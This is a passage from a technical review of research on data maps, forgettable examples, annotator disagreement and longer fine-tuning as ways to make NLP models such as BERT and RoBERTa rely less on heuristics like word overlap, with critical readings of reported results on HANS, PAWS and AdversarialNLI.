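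Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2025) made a much larger set of comparisons in *FTFT* (this is a different Du from the one who ranked MNLI's words). The original method takes a lot of compute because it trains the same large model twice, once to draw the map and once on the selected examples. They tested whether a smaller "reference model" that takes less compute to train could draw the map for the "main model." The resulting method, FTFT (fine-tuning by transferring training dynamics), also stops the main model's training early.

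The main model was DeBERTaV3-Large, with 304 million weights. For natural language inference, it was trained on MNLI and tested out of distribution on AdversarialNLI, which people wrote in three rounds to trick models. The table gives accuracy, along with training compute relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Cost | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
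| All | 100% | 91.2% | 59.9% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| Ambiguous third, mapped by the same model | 200% | 90.9% | 59.0% | 46.1% | 41.9% |
| Ambiguous third, mapped by DeBERTaV3-Small, stopped early | 52% | 90.7% | 59.4% | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| Ambiguous third, mapped by ELECTRA-Base, stopped early | 80% | 90.0% | 60.8% | 47.4% | 44.2% |
| Ambiguous third, mapped by BERT-Large | 213% | 89.4% | 62.0% | 48.6% | 44.7% |
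| Ambiguous third, mapped by TinyBERT | 101% | 89.3% | 42.5% | 34.4% | 33.6% |

The original recipe (second row) did not make the model more robust. Its three scores differ from those of ordinary training by about one point or less, while scores typically varied by one or two points between runs. So the gains in *Dataset Cartography* did not carry over to this model and this harder test.

Du and colleagues say that FTFT improves robustness and reduces training compute by up to about 50%. On natural language inference, the largest saving and the accuracy gain came from different runs. The run with the largest saving used 52% as much compute as ordinary training but only matched its accuracy. With ELECTRA-Base as the reference model, accuracy rose by one to two points, but compute fell by only 20%.

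In hate speech detection experiments, FTFT scored higher than ordinary training on all six test sets with either DeBERTaV3-Small or ELECTRA-Base as the reference model. It used 78% as much compute as ordinary training with DeBERTaV3-Small and 108% with ELECTRA-Base, because the training set is much smaller and stopping early saves less.

They also decided when to stop by checking accuracy on development data from the out-of-distribution tests. Someone who doesn't yet know how a model will fail has no such data.

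The maps transferred between models. The ambiguous examples identified with small and large versions of DeBERTaV3 overlapped nearly as much as those from two runs of the same version. The main exceptions were very weak reference models. When the ambiguous examples came from TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million weights, training on them cut the main model's accuracy in round 1 by 17 points but had little effect on its MNLI accuracy.

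To explain this, Du and colleagues split the MNLI training examples for each reference model into the 10% with the lowest confidence and the other 90%, then tracked the median probability in each group across epochs. With DeBERTaV3-Base and ELECTRA-Base, the larger group's median was already high after the first epoch, and the low-confidence group's rose gradually during the later ones. With TinyBERT and ELECTRA-Small, the larger group's median rose gradually, and the low-confidence group's stayed near zero throughout.

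For a weak model, then, the examples whose probabilities change are fairly easy ones that it is still learning. They look ambiguous for the same reason that the immediately learned example looked ambiguous when the invented run stopped after two epochs.

This is some of the more direct evidence on whether models learn hard examples late or never, and only the stronger models made progress on the low-confidence group. The order in which models learned the groups proves little, since a group chosen for its low average probability is bound to lag behind, but the selection didn't determine whether it would catch up. The low-confidence group may contain few counterexamples to any particular heuristic, because Du and colleagues, like Swayamdipta and colleagues, sorted examples by probability rather than by artifact.

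Their figures also show that the "ambiguous" and "hard-to-learn" groups can contain nearly the same examples. When they took the top third by variability as ambiguous and the bottom third by confidence as hard-to-learn, 64.2% of MNLI was in neither group for RoBERTa-Large. The two groups together therefore covered only 35.8% of the data, so about 92% of the ambiguous examples were also hard-to-learn. For TinyBERT, the same calculation gives 13%. If the original RoBERTa-large run on MNLI was similar, its ambiguous and hard-to-learn subsets differed in fewer than one example in ten, and the 1.6-point gap between their scores on NLI Diagnostics is weak evidence about the two regions.

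### Data maps for larger language models

A chat model produces a sequence of tokens instead of choosing one label, so a data map needs a different probability. Two recent papers use the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *n* tokens in the target answer:

*p* = (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *q*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation of *p* across epochs or checkpoints, as before.

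This makes long answers comparable with short ones, but it can hide a low probability on the token that matters. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of .95, lowering one decisive token to .05 reduces *p* only from .95 to about .90. A model could learn that token late in training and the example would still look easy. The problem doesn't arise when the answer is a single letter, as in many multiple-choice tests.

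In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested whether selecting difficult examples helps Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. On three multiple-choice datasets, random selection was often as good as selection by low confidence, high variability or three other measures of difficulty. Selection by high variability did consistently well on only one of the datasets, Social IQa.

They also trained OLMo on parts of a 50,000-example sample from Tülu 3, a broad collection of instructions and answers. After training on the most variable 1% (500 examples), it scored 7.5% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4% after training on a random 1%. With the most variable 5%, it scored 49.7%, slightly more than with a random 5%. The low BBH score at 1% resembles the WinoGrande failure, but the same model did not do worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where it scored 61.6%,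 compared with 60.9% for the random 1%.

Pandia and colleagues blame poor coverage, meaning that the most difficult examples come from too few parts of the dataset. They grouped the training examples by the model's internal representations and compared each subset's mix of groups with the mix in the full data. On the three multiple-choice datasets, the more a subset's mix differed from the full mix, the lower the accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They note that this doesn't establish cause. Better coverage could also explain the WinoGrande repair, since swapping in easy examples makes a subset more like the full dataset.

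*Hidden Cartographer* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) got better results from data maps by avoiding their extremes. It scored each example by scaling confidence and variability to a 0–1 range, adding them with equal weight and subtracting a penalty for distance from the typical example. Among the suddenly learned examples in the earlier table, the sum before the penalty is highest for those learned in epoch 2 or 3 and much lower for those learned immediately or in the last epoch.

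LLaMA-2-7B averaged 51.5% on five medical tests when trained on a selected 15% of a medical training set, compared with 48.6% for a random 15% and 53.1% for the full set. The selection method first uses a small predictor to choose which 30% of the examples experts should label, then draws a data map to pick half of those. Most of the gain came from the map. Choosing the 30% at random and using the map only for the final selection still gave 51.0%. Using the predictor first and making the final selection at random gave 48.6%, the same as random selection throughout.

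Both papers measure a model's accuracy when data is limited, and neither includes a challenge set. A subset that raises accuracy on medical exam questions could weaken the model's heuristics, or it could strengthen them if the tests contain the same artifacts as the training data.

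## Why some examples are learned late or never

It is hard to tell from a data map what makes an example difficult, as one SNLI pair quoted in *HypoNLI* (2020) shows. The premise describes "a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring." The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat," and the label is entailment. The pair is a counterexample to the negation heuristic, because the word *no* goes with contradiction 82.7% of the time in SNLI. But the label is debatable, since a man without a shirt can have chest hair. A model must also connect "fitting" with "wrangles." If a model never learned this pair, the probabilities it gave the label during training wouldn't show which of these problems was responsible.

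### Wrong labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, or about 400, and retrained RoBERTa-large to see where mislabeled examples end up on a data map. The flipped examples moved toward low confidence, and some also moved toward higher variability. A simple classifier given only each example's confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a balanced test set, while one given only variability reached an F1 score of 70%.

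This was an easy test because Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped only easy-to-learn examples, to avoid picking ones whose labels were already wrong. The model had been confident about the original labels, so it gave the flipped ones a low probability. Real mistakes are probably more common on sentences that are hard to judge. The test also had no separate group of correctly labeled counterexamples, which could have equally low confidence. It therefore shows that a wrong label on an easy example causes low confidence, but not that low confidence usually means a wrong label.

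To check the second point, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran the classifier on the original training sets and sampled examples it flagged as mislabeled and examples it didn't. Two of the researchers relabeled the samples without seeing the original labels or the classifier's output.

| Dataset | Examples flagged | Mislabeled or ambiguous, flagged sample | Mislabeled or ambiguous, unflagged sample |
|---|---|---|---|
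| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |

The paper describes samples of 50 from each group, but the classifier flagged only 31 WinoGrande examples, so the sample from that group must have been smaller. The percentages also combine mislabeled examples with ones that have no clear answer.

Most of the flagged examples were bad, but they were probably a minority of all the bad examples. In WinoGrande, if 13% of the unflagged examples are bad, that is about 5,200, compared with about 21 of the 31 flagged. In SNLI, the same calculation gives about 19,400 bad examples among the unflagged and 11,400 among the flagged, but this estimate is very rough because the 4% rate for unflagged examples comes from only two bad examples in a sample of 50.

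The remaining 24% of SNLI's flagged examples, or about 3,600, had clear and correct labels. Some may be counterexamples to a heuristic, but Swayamdipta and colleagues didn't check them for artifacts.

### Disagreement between annotators

Some examples have no single correct label. Each example in SNLI's development set has labels from five people, so Swayamdipta and colleagues could measure how often each annotator agreed with the majority of the other four. They added the development set to RoBERTa-large's training data and compared this agreement with the model's confidence. Annotators tended to agree on examples with high confidence and often disagreed on those with low confidence. Given an example's confidence, its variability added little information about agreement. The "ambiguous" region of a data map is therefore not a good guide to which examples people find ambiguous.

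Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used a finer measure of disagreement. ChaosNLI is a collection of about 1,500 SNLI and 1,600 MNLI examples with 100 people's labels for each. If *p*꜀ is the share of people who chose label *c*, the annotation entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*꜀ ln *p*꜀

It is 0 when everyone agrees and ln 3, or about 1.10, when the labels split evenly three ways.

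Steele fine-tuned six models, with 66 million to 3 billion weights, for five epochs on a mix of most of the ChaosNLI examples and 20,000 ordinary ones. He recorded the loss on each ChaosNLI example at 39 points in training and averaged these losses to get the area under the example's loss curve, which is larger for examples that a model learns late or never.

Across 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, the rank correlation between entropy and this area ranged from 0.06 to 0.43. It was always positive, so models tended to be slower to learn the examples people disagreed about. But even the highest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between examples. On MNLI, no correlation was above 0.20. Steele suggests that MNLI's many genres make examples difficult in ways unrelated to disagreement.

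Only 33% of the examples with the most disagreement were in the hard-to-learn region of the data map, and only 24% of the examples with the least disagreement were in the easy-to-learn region. Steele also points out that the examples people agree on may partly overlap with those that contain artifacts. A model could therefore learn an uncontroversial example early by using a heuristic, and the correlation with human agreement would look the same.

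### Rising loss under LoRA

The more surprising result concerns LoRA, whose rank sets the size of the additions it trains. Steele compared "contested" examples (entropy of at least 0.7) with "clean" ones (entropy below 0.4). The table shows how the average loss on the assigned label changed from the start to the end of training on SNLI.

| Model and method | Contested | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, LoRA rank 4 | +0.170 | −0.586 |
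| RoBERTa, LoRA rank 16 | +0.161 | −0.675 |
| RoBERTa, full fine-tuning | −0.751 | −1.054 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA rank 4 | +0.098 | −0.467 |

Under LoRA, all six models became less likely to give contested examples their assigned labels, even though those examples were in the training data. A rise of 0.170 in loss multiplies a label's probability by *e*^−0.170, or about 0.84, so a label that started at 0.33 would end at 0.28. The four smaller models did not show this drop under full fine-tuning, and Steele did not run that comparison for the two Qwen models.

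Steele's term for this, "un-learning," is inaccurate because the models had not yet learned these labels. Their output layers started with random weights, so a probability near one third was no better than chance.

Steele attributes the effect to the limited capacity of LoRA, whose small additions can't fit both groups at once. Another possibility is that the LoRA runs were at an earlier stage of learning. He used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, for every method. In one set of RoBERTa runs, accuracy on held-out ChaosNLI examples was 54.1% with LoRA at rank 4 and 66.7% with full fine-tuning. A model that has learned the common patterns but not yet the exceptions will give the exceptions a lower probability than random guessing would. In the planted-digit experiment by Utama and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on wrong digits fell almost to zero in this way before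 it recovered. Longer LoRA runs, or runs with a higher learning rate, could show whether the loss on contested examples eventually falls too.

Steele rules out overconfidence as the main cause because full fine-tuning made predictions much more confident without raising the loss. That argument is weak, since confidence raises the loss only on examples a model gets wrong, and the fully fine-tuned model had fit many of the contested labels.

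The "contested" group leaves out some examples on which people were evenly divided. A 50–50 split between two labels has an entropy of 0.693, just under the threshold, while a 70–25–5 split has an entropy of 0.746 and counts as contested. The group therefore contains only examples for which at least a few people chose each of the three labels.

### Examples that models forget

Counterexamples are harder to find this way, because an experimenter would have to know the heuristic in advance. One method that doesn't require knowing the heuristic is to look for examples that a model gets right and later gets wrong. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, call each such change a forgetting event. They call an example "unforgettable" if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. They checked each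 example only when it came up in a batch, so they missed any forgetting and relearning between checks.

In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 31.3% of the training examples were unforgettable in all five runs, meaning they were never misclassified once learned. Forgetting is related to late learning but distinct from it, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late a network first got an example right and how often it forgot that example.

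Forgetting doesn't distinguish counterexamples from label errors either. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the most frequently forgotten images were among those 20%, and none of the 20% were unforgettable.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, applied the idea to MNLI. They counted an example as forgettable if a model forgot it at least once or never learned it. Besides BERT, they used a weak bag-of-words model, which ignores word order because it represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors. They expected the weak model to rely more on simple cues and therefore fail on more counterexamples. The weak model had 63,390 forgettable examples, or 16% of the training set, and BERT had 17,748.

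The table shows how many hypotheses contained one of six words, such as *not*, *never* and *any*, that are associated with contradiction.

| MNLI training examples | Contradictions with such a word | Other examples with such a word |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Forgettable for the bag-of-words model | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Forgettable for BERT | 14.2% | 12.3% |

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that forgettable examples contain more counterexamples than a random sample would. For negation, the difference is small, as the share of non-contradiction examples with a negation word rose only from 10.4% to 11.5%. Most of the contradictions that support the heuristic are gone, which is a bigger change. The remaining examples no longer favor the heuristic, but nearly nine in ten of them contain no negation words.

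Word overlap shows a similar reversal. In the full dataset, the average overlap score was 0.33 for entailment and 0.22 for the other labels. Among the weak model's forgettable examples, it was 0.26 for entailment and 0.30 for the others, so high overlap was slight evidence against entailment.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs and on only the forgettable examples for three more. The second stage raised HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second stage on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%, so the gain depended on which examples they chose. BERT's own forgettable examples raised HANS accuracy less, to 68.9%.

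At least part of the gain came from BERT becoming less likely to answer "entailment," so it may not have learned much new grammar. After the first stage, BERT could already separate many of the HANS entailments from the non-entailments, but only if the experimenters counted an answer as "entailment" when its probability was very high. After the second stage, the best cutoff was the usual 0.5.

On PAWS, the same method raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%. About 69% of the pairs in the Quora portion of PAWS are non-paraphrases, so a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would have done considerably better.

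The method finds different counterexamples depending on which model's forgettable examples it uses. The bag-of-words model's forgettable examples did not improve accuracy on MNLI-hard, which targets artifacts in the hypothesis. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used the forgettable examples of a model trained only on the hypotheses, accuracy on MNLI-hard rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. So the method works without a list of artifacts, but knowing which kind of heuristic to look for still helps.

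### Usable information

All of these measures depend on the course of training. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure difficulty with finished models and held-out examples instead. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty inputs, from which it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise usable information (PVI) of an example with input *x* and label *y* is

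PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *g*(*y*)

Here *g*′ is the probability from the copy given the inputs, and *g* is the probability from the other copy. With three equally common labels, *g* is one third. If *g*′ is .95, the PVI is about 1.5 bits. If *g*′ is .01, the PVI is about −5.1 bits, which means the sentences made the model much worse at predicting the label.

The model never trains on the examples whose PVI is measured, so a high PVI can't come from memorizing the example. PVI estimates also change slowly during fine-tuning. For BERT on SNLI, estimates from the first and fifth epochs had a correlation of 0.84, so an example that is difficult after one epoch usually stays difficult.

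The measure also links difficulty more directly to the overlap heuristic. Ethayarajh and colleagues grouped SNLI test examples by how many words the premise and hypothesis share. Entailments with no shared words were the hardest on average, and contradictions with no shared words were the easiest. A model that used overlap as evidence of entailment would produce this pattern.

But an entailment with no shared words can also require more knowledge. One of the ten hardest examples for BERT pairs "Women enjoying a game of table tennis" with "Women are playing ping pong." Its PVI of −8.7 means that BERT assigned a probability of about 0.0008 to the correct label, entailment. The pair goes against the heuristic because its overlap is low, but labeling it correctly also requires the knowledge that table tennis and ping pong are the same game. Lai and colleagues' paired questions are better evidence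 that the difficulty of a skill can itself delay learning, because the versions that BERT learned later didn't contradict the heuristic.

The same list includes a premise about a woman laughing and the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing," labeled entailment. That label is wrong, but the pair's PVI of −7.9 is close to that of the ping-pong example. A low PVI is therefore no better than low confidence at separating correct labels from mistakes.

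However, PVI can isolate one source of difficulty if the model sees only part of the input. For SNLI entailment examples, BERT got an average of 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone, compared with 1.19 from both sentences. For contradictions, it got 0.59 and 1.31. If an example has a high PVI from the hypothesis alone, hypothesis artifacts may be enough to solve it.

This would let researchers count how many such examples lie in each region of a data map, but no one appears to have published that count. *WANLI* (2022), which uses data maps to build a new inference dataset, says ambiguous examples contain fewer spurious correlations and credits the finding to Gardner and colleagues (2021). It suggests that counterexamples look ambiguous because models take more epochs to learn them. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the regions have distinct ranges of average PVI, but that comparison doesn't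 isolate how much the hypothesis alone reveals about the label.

Even such a count would have to allow for wrong labels. The mislabeled pair about the laughing woman would probably count as "hard" by Gururangan and colleagues' test, because the word *not* is associated with contradiction.

### Upweighting or deleting late examples

Late learning is weak evidence that an example contradicts a heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 MNLI examples that contradict the overlap heuristic. Even if all 261 were among the 17,748 MNLI examples that are forgettable for BERT, they would make up only 1.5% of that group. Giving late examples more weight therefore mostly gives more weight to examples that don't contradict the heuristic.

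That can still help, as the HANS results after the second stage of fine-tuning show, but BERT had already trained on the whole dataset before that stage. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also trained BERT on forgettable examples alone and compared it with models trained on random samples of the same size.

| Training examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Forgettable for BERT (17,748) | 49.6% | 37.9% |
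| Random (17,748) | 74.7% | 50.8% |
| Forgettable for the bag-of-words model (63,390) | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| Random (63,390) | 79.9% | 51.8% |

On HANS, the model in the first row did worse than chance. This could be because some labels were wrong, or because the examples that are difficult for BERT contain cues that point the opposite way. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the examples, but didn't check the labels. The weak model's forgettable examples did less damage, perhaps because they included many ordinary examples that would be easy for a better model.

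*Generalization in NLI* (2021) also reports that training only on ambiguous or hard MNLI examples did not improve performance, so its experiments began with 25% of the easy examples and added difficult ones later.

Deleting late-learned examples carries the opposite risk of losing useful counterexamples. If an automatic filter removed the 3% of MNLI with the lowest confidence, the same share that Swayamdipta and colleagues' classifier flagged in SNLI, it would delete about 11,800 examples. Many of these would probably have bad labels, but the deleted examples could also include all 261 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. The experimenter would see almost no sign of this loss in ordinary development accuracy, because such counterexamples are too rare to affect it much.

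## Longer fine-tuning and accuracy on counterexamples

Training for longer is an alternative to reweighting or deleting training examples. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, kept rising for about seven epochs after its accuracy on MNLI had leveled off. This is the best evidence that a model can keep learning from counterexamples after its ordinary accuracy stops improving. Extra epochs don't always help, though, and their benefit seems to depend largely on how many counterexamples the training data contain.

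### Twenty epochs on MNLI and QQP

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four, with five random seeds for each model. They tested the MNLI models on HANS and the QQP models on PAWS, the challenge set of question pairs with swapped words. They plotted the smaller BERT's accuracy after every epoch. Its accuracy on MNLI and QQP leveled off around epoch 3, but its accuracy on both challenge sets rose until about epoch 10 (roughly 123,000 steps for MNLI).

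They also separately tracked MNLI non-entailments in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Training loss on these examples fell more slowly than the average and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Accuracy on development pairs of the same kind leveled off around epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for the whole development set.

BERT never trained on the development pairs, so its accuracy on the counterexamples among them would not have kept rising if it had only memorized those in its training data. These pairs are also ordinary MNLI sentences, so the late improvement isn't specific to the HANS templates. After epoch 10, the loss on the training counterexamples was still falling but accuracy on new ones wasn't improving, so by then BERT was probably just memorizing the remaining training counterexamples.

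The size of the gain is less clear. Tu and colleagues describe it as "more than 30% improvement" on the challenge sets, which is probably a relative increase. A 30% relative increase would take BERT from 48% to its average score of 62.5% on HANS, a gain of about 14 points. If the gain were 30 percentage points, BERT would have started near 32% on HANS and 6% on PAWS, where its average score was 36.1%. Those starting scores are below the 50% on HANS and roughly 31% on PAWS that a model relying only on overlap would get.

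Even that is a rough estimate. For the averages, Tu and colleagues used the checkpoint from each run with the best accuracy on in-distribution development data, not the final one. That accuracy was nearly flat after epoch 3, so the chosen checkpoint could come from almost any later epoch.

### Comparison with three-epoch models

Tu and colleagues also support their claim by comparing their 62.5% on HANS with the 53.8% that an earlier paper reported for BERT. The 8.7-point gap may overstate the benefit of longer training, because other researchers got higher scores with only three epochs.

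| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | Epochs | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, average of 100 runs | 3 | 56.7% |
| Utama and colleagues, ordinary training | 3 | 61.5% |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, before their second stage | 3 | 62.9% |
| Tu and colleagues, average of 5 runs | Up to 20 | 62.5% |

The 56.7% is the average of the six category scores that McCoy and colleagues report. The three-epoch results differ from each other by about six points, so differences in software, settings or random seeds can matter as much as 17 extra epochs. This table alone would give no reason to think that longer training helps.

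The epoch-by-epoch curve is better evidence because each run uses the same software, data and random seed at epoch 3 and epoch 10, so none of these can explain the rise.

Another weakness of the curve concerns the learning rate. In most BERT fine-tuning, the learning rate rises during the first 10% of training and then falls steadily to zero. It would therefore reach zero at the end of a three-epoch run but still be about 94% of its peak after epoch 3 of a 20-epoch run. If Tu and colleagues used such a schedule, they saved their epoch-3 checkpoint before the learning rate had fallen much, and a run planned to last three epochs might have scored higher on HANS. A fairer test would be to train separate models for 3, 5, 10 and 20 epochs, each with its own complete schedule.

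The paper gives two different standard deviations across seeds for the 62.5% score, 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger number is more believable because two of the three HANS categories have standard deviations of nearly five points.

### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues attribute BERT's late improvement to counterexamples in the training data. They found 727 completely overlapping counterexamples in MNLI. BERT trains on about one of these every 17 batches of 32 examples, and by epoch 10 it has trained on each of them ten times.

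To test whether models depend on such pairs, they removed increasing shares of MNLI's non-entailment examples, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as a result. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models that had never been pretrained. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better. When they removed the same number of examples at random, HANS accuracy did not change.

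The caption of the published plot suggests that the 6.4% refers to the whole training set. If so, it amounts to about 25,000 examples, 35 times the number with complete overlap, and most of the removed examples must be pairs with partial overlap. That fits the few-example experiments by Utama and colleagues, in which RoBERTa acquired the overlap heuristic from samples with almost no completely overlapping pairs.

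The removal takes away examples from which a model could learn to use grammar, and it also makes overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data. Either effect could lower the HANS score, and the experiment can't separate them. Tu and colleagues also don't report accuracy by epoch after the removal. Those figures would be the most direct test of their explanation, because if counterexamples cause the late rise, a model trained without them should show no rise between epochs 3 and 10.

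Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with three inference datasets, which raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 QQP pairs (0.06% of the dataset) whose two questions contain exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. PAWS accuracy fell to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain from the extra datasets. When they instead removed 228 random pairs, accuracy was 44.3%.

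Training on several datasets also raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from pairs whose hypothesis rearranges the premise's words.

| HANS category | MNLI only | MNLI with other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis rearranges the premise's words | 75.8% | 89.5% |
| Hypothesis is a contiguous stretch of the premise | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| Hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 59.1% | 61.9% |

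Tu and colleagues point out that 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the rearranged kind, which leaves about 109 for the other two categories. This fits their view that a model improves on the kinds of counterexample in its training data but not on other kinds. RoBERTa beat BERT by 12.7 points on rearranged words and by about 11 on each of the other two categories, which doesn't clearly show the same pattern, although they say it does.

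### Why PAWS improved less

After long training, BERT scores 36.1% on PAWS, only 2.6 points above the earlier result of 33.5%. That difference is about 18 of the 677 pairs in the test set. The full set of results also makes it hard to interpret.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
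| Larger BERT | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

A BERT without pretraining did better on PAWS than the pretrained BERT, although it was much worse at QQP. It probably wasn't better at noticing when words had been swapped. Random guessing would score 50% on PAWS, so a model that scores in the low thirties can improve by following the heuristic less consistently. A gain of two or three points therefore doesn't show that BERT learned anything about word order.

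A shortage of counterexamples may partly explain the weak result. By another count in the paper, QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words, or about one in every 46 batches of 32 pairs. Tu and colleagues think PAWS also requires more examples because its sentences are harder. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have deeper parse trees. BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell as sentences got longer and more complex.

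Researchers checked this by training models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. Accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with all the examples. Part of this difference comes from how the two sets were built. A model trained on part of HANS has already seen the templates that generate the rest, while PAWS is more varied. The experiment supports the idea that some counterexamples take more data to learn from, but it overstates how easily models would learn the HANS patterns from natural sentences.

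### How much runs differ

Tu and colleagues could detect an effect of training length partly because they followed the same runs over time. The effect is much harder to detect by comparing separate runs. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models that differed only in the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. Their MNLI scores were nearly equal, but their accuracy on HANS counterexamples varied widely.

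| HANS counterexamples | Lowest run | Average | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged words | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| Contiguous stretch | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| Complete phrase | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

Suppose that training for ten epochs instead of three raises accuracy on rearranged words by five points. With a standard deviation of 12 points, an experimenter would need about 90 models for each training length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a ten-point difference with the same probability would take about 23 models for each length, but most papers compare five runs or fewer.

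The runs also agreed closely on ordinary examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI's development pairs, and all 100 runs got the same 526 pairs wrong. Some of these pairs have questionable labels, and others are non-entailments with high overlap, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence that the models rely on the overlap heuristic.

It is unclear whether longer training would bring the weakest runs up to the strongest. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the runs that did well on rearranged words and those that did badly lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of low loss in weight space, and a model can't easily move between basins without its loss rising. If three epochs are enough to settle which basin a model is in, extra epochs might improve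 some runs and leave others relying on overlap. Tu and colleagues report an average over five seeds, which can't show whether every run improved a little or a few improved a lot.

### A model that got worse in its third epoch

In one earlier experiment, an additional epoch made a model rely more on heuristics. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned the larger version of MT-DNN on MNLI and tested it on the HANS counterexamples after each of three epochs. MT-DNN is a BERT model that has already been trained on nine language tasks at once.

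| Epoch | MNLI | HANS counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.66% | 44.09% |
| 2 | 86.69% | 47.40% |
| 3 | 86.59% | 42.49% |

Between epochs 2 and 3, accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, but accuracy on the counterexamples fell by nearly five points. That drop is an average that includes larger changes in both directions. The epoch-3 scores in the table below are calculated from the changes that Chien and Kalita report.

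| Counterexamples in HANS | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sentences | 62.5% | 38.1% |
| Relative clause attached to the subject | 74.9% | 55.8% |
| Prepositional phrase attached to the subject | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| Two nouns joined by *and* | 93.4% | 81.0% |
| Clause after a verb such as *believed* | 34.2% | 46.0% |
| Adverb such as *maybe* or *hopefully* | 9.3% | 33.6% |

Accuracy fell on four kinds of counterexample, all of which depend on sentence structure, and rose on two, which depend on the meaning of particular words. Since some kinds improved, the model can't simply have become more likely to answer "entailment". Chien and Kalita conclude that attending to words like *believed* and *maybe* helps a model on MNLI, but complex syntax is rarely needed, so further training on it strengthens the syntactic heuristics.

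They suggest that MT-DNN improved because it relearned from MNLI some knowledge it had lost while training on the other tasks. An ordinary BERT of the same size scored 90.3% on the verb examples and 34.6% on the adverbs, far above MT-DNN at epoch 2. If that explanation is right, the gains come from relearning, not from learning from rare counterexamples for the first time.

This experiment conflicts with the BERT curve less than it seems to. It covers only three epochs, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose until about epoch 10, so a fourth or fifth epoch might have reversed the decline. The nine tasks also include MNLI, so the model had seen the training set before its "first" epoch. Chien and Kalita report no repeated runs, and BERT's HANS scores vary so widely with the random seed that a five-point drop in one run is weak evidence of a trend. The drops of 15 to 24 points on individual constructions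 are harder to dismiss.

### Longer training on small datasets

Two other papers from 2020 also recommend training BERT for longer, but their reason is that three epochs may be too few for the model to learn the task at all from a small dataset.

In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared fine-tuning the larger BERT for three epochs with fine-tuning it for longer, using 20 seeds for each final result. (This is not the Zhang who built PAWS.) The datasets included small ones and 1,000-example samples of larger ones. MRPC is a set of news paraphrases, and CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical. The datasets use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

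| Training data | Three epochs | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 67.5 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 74.0 | 77.4 |
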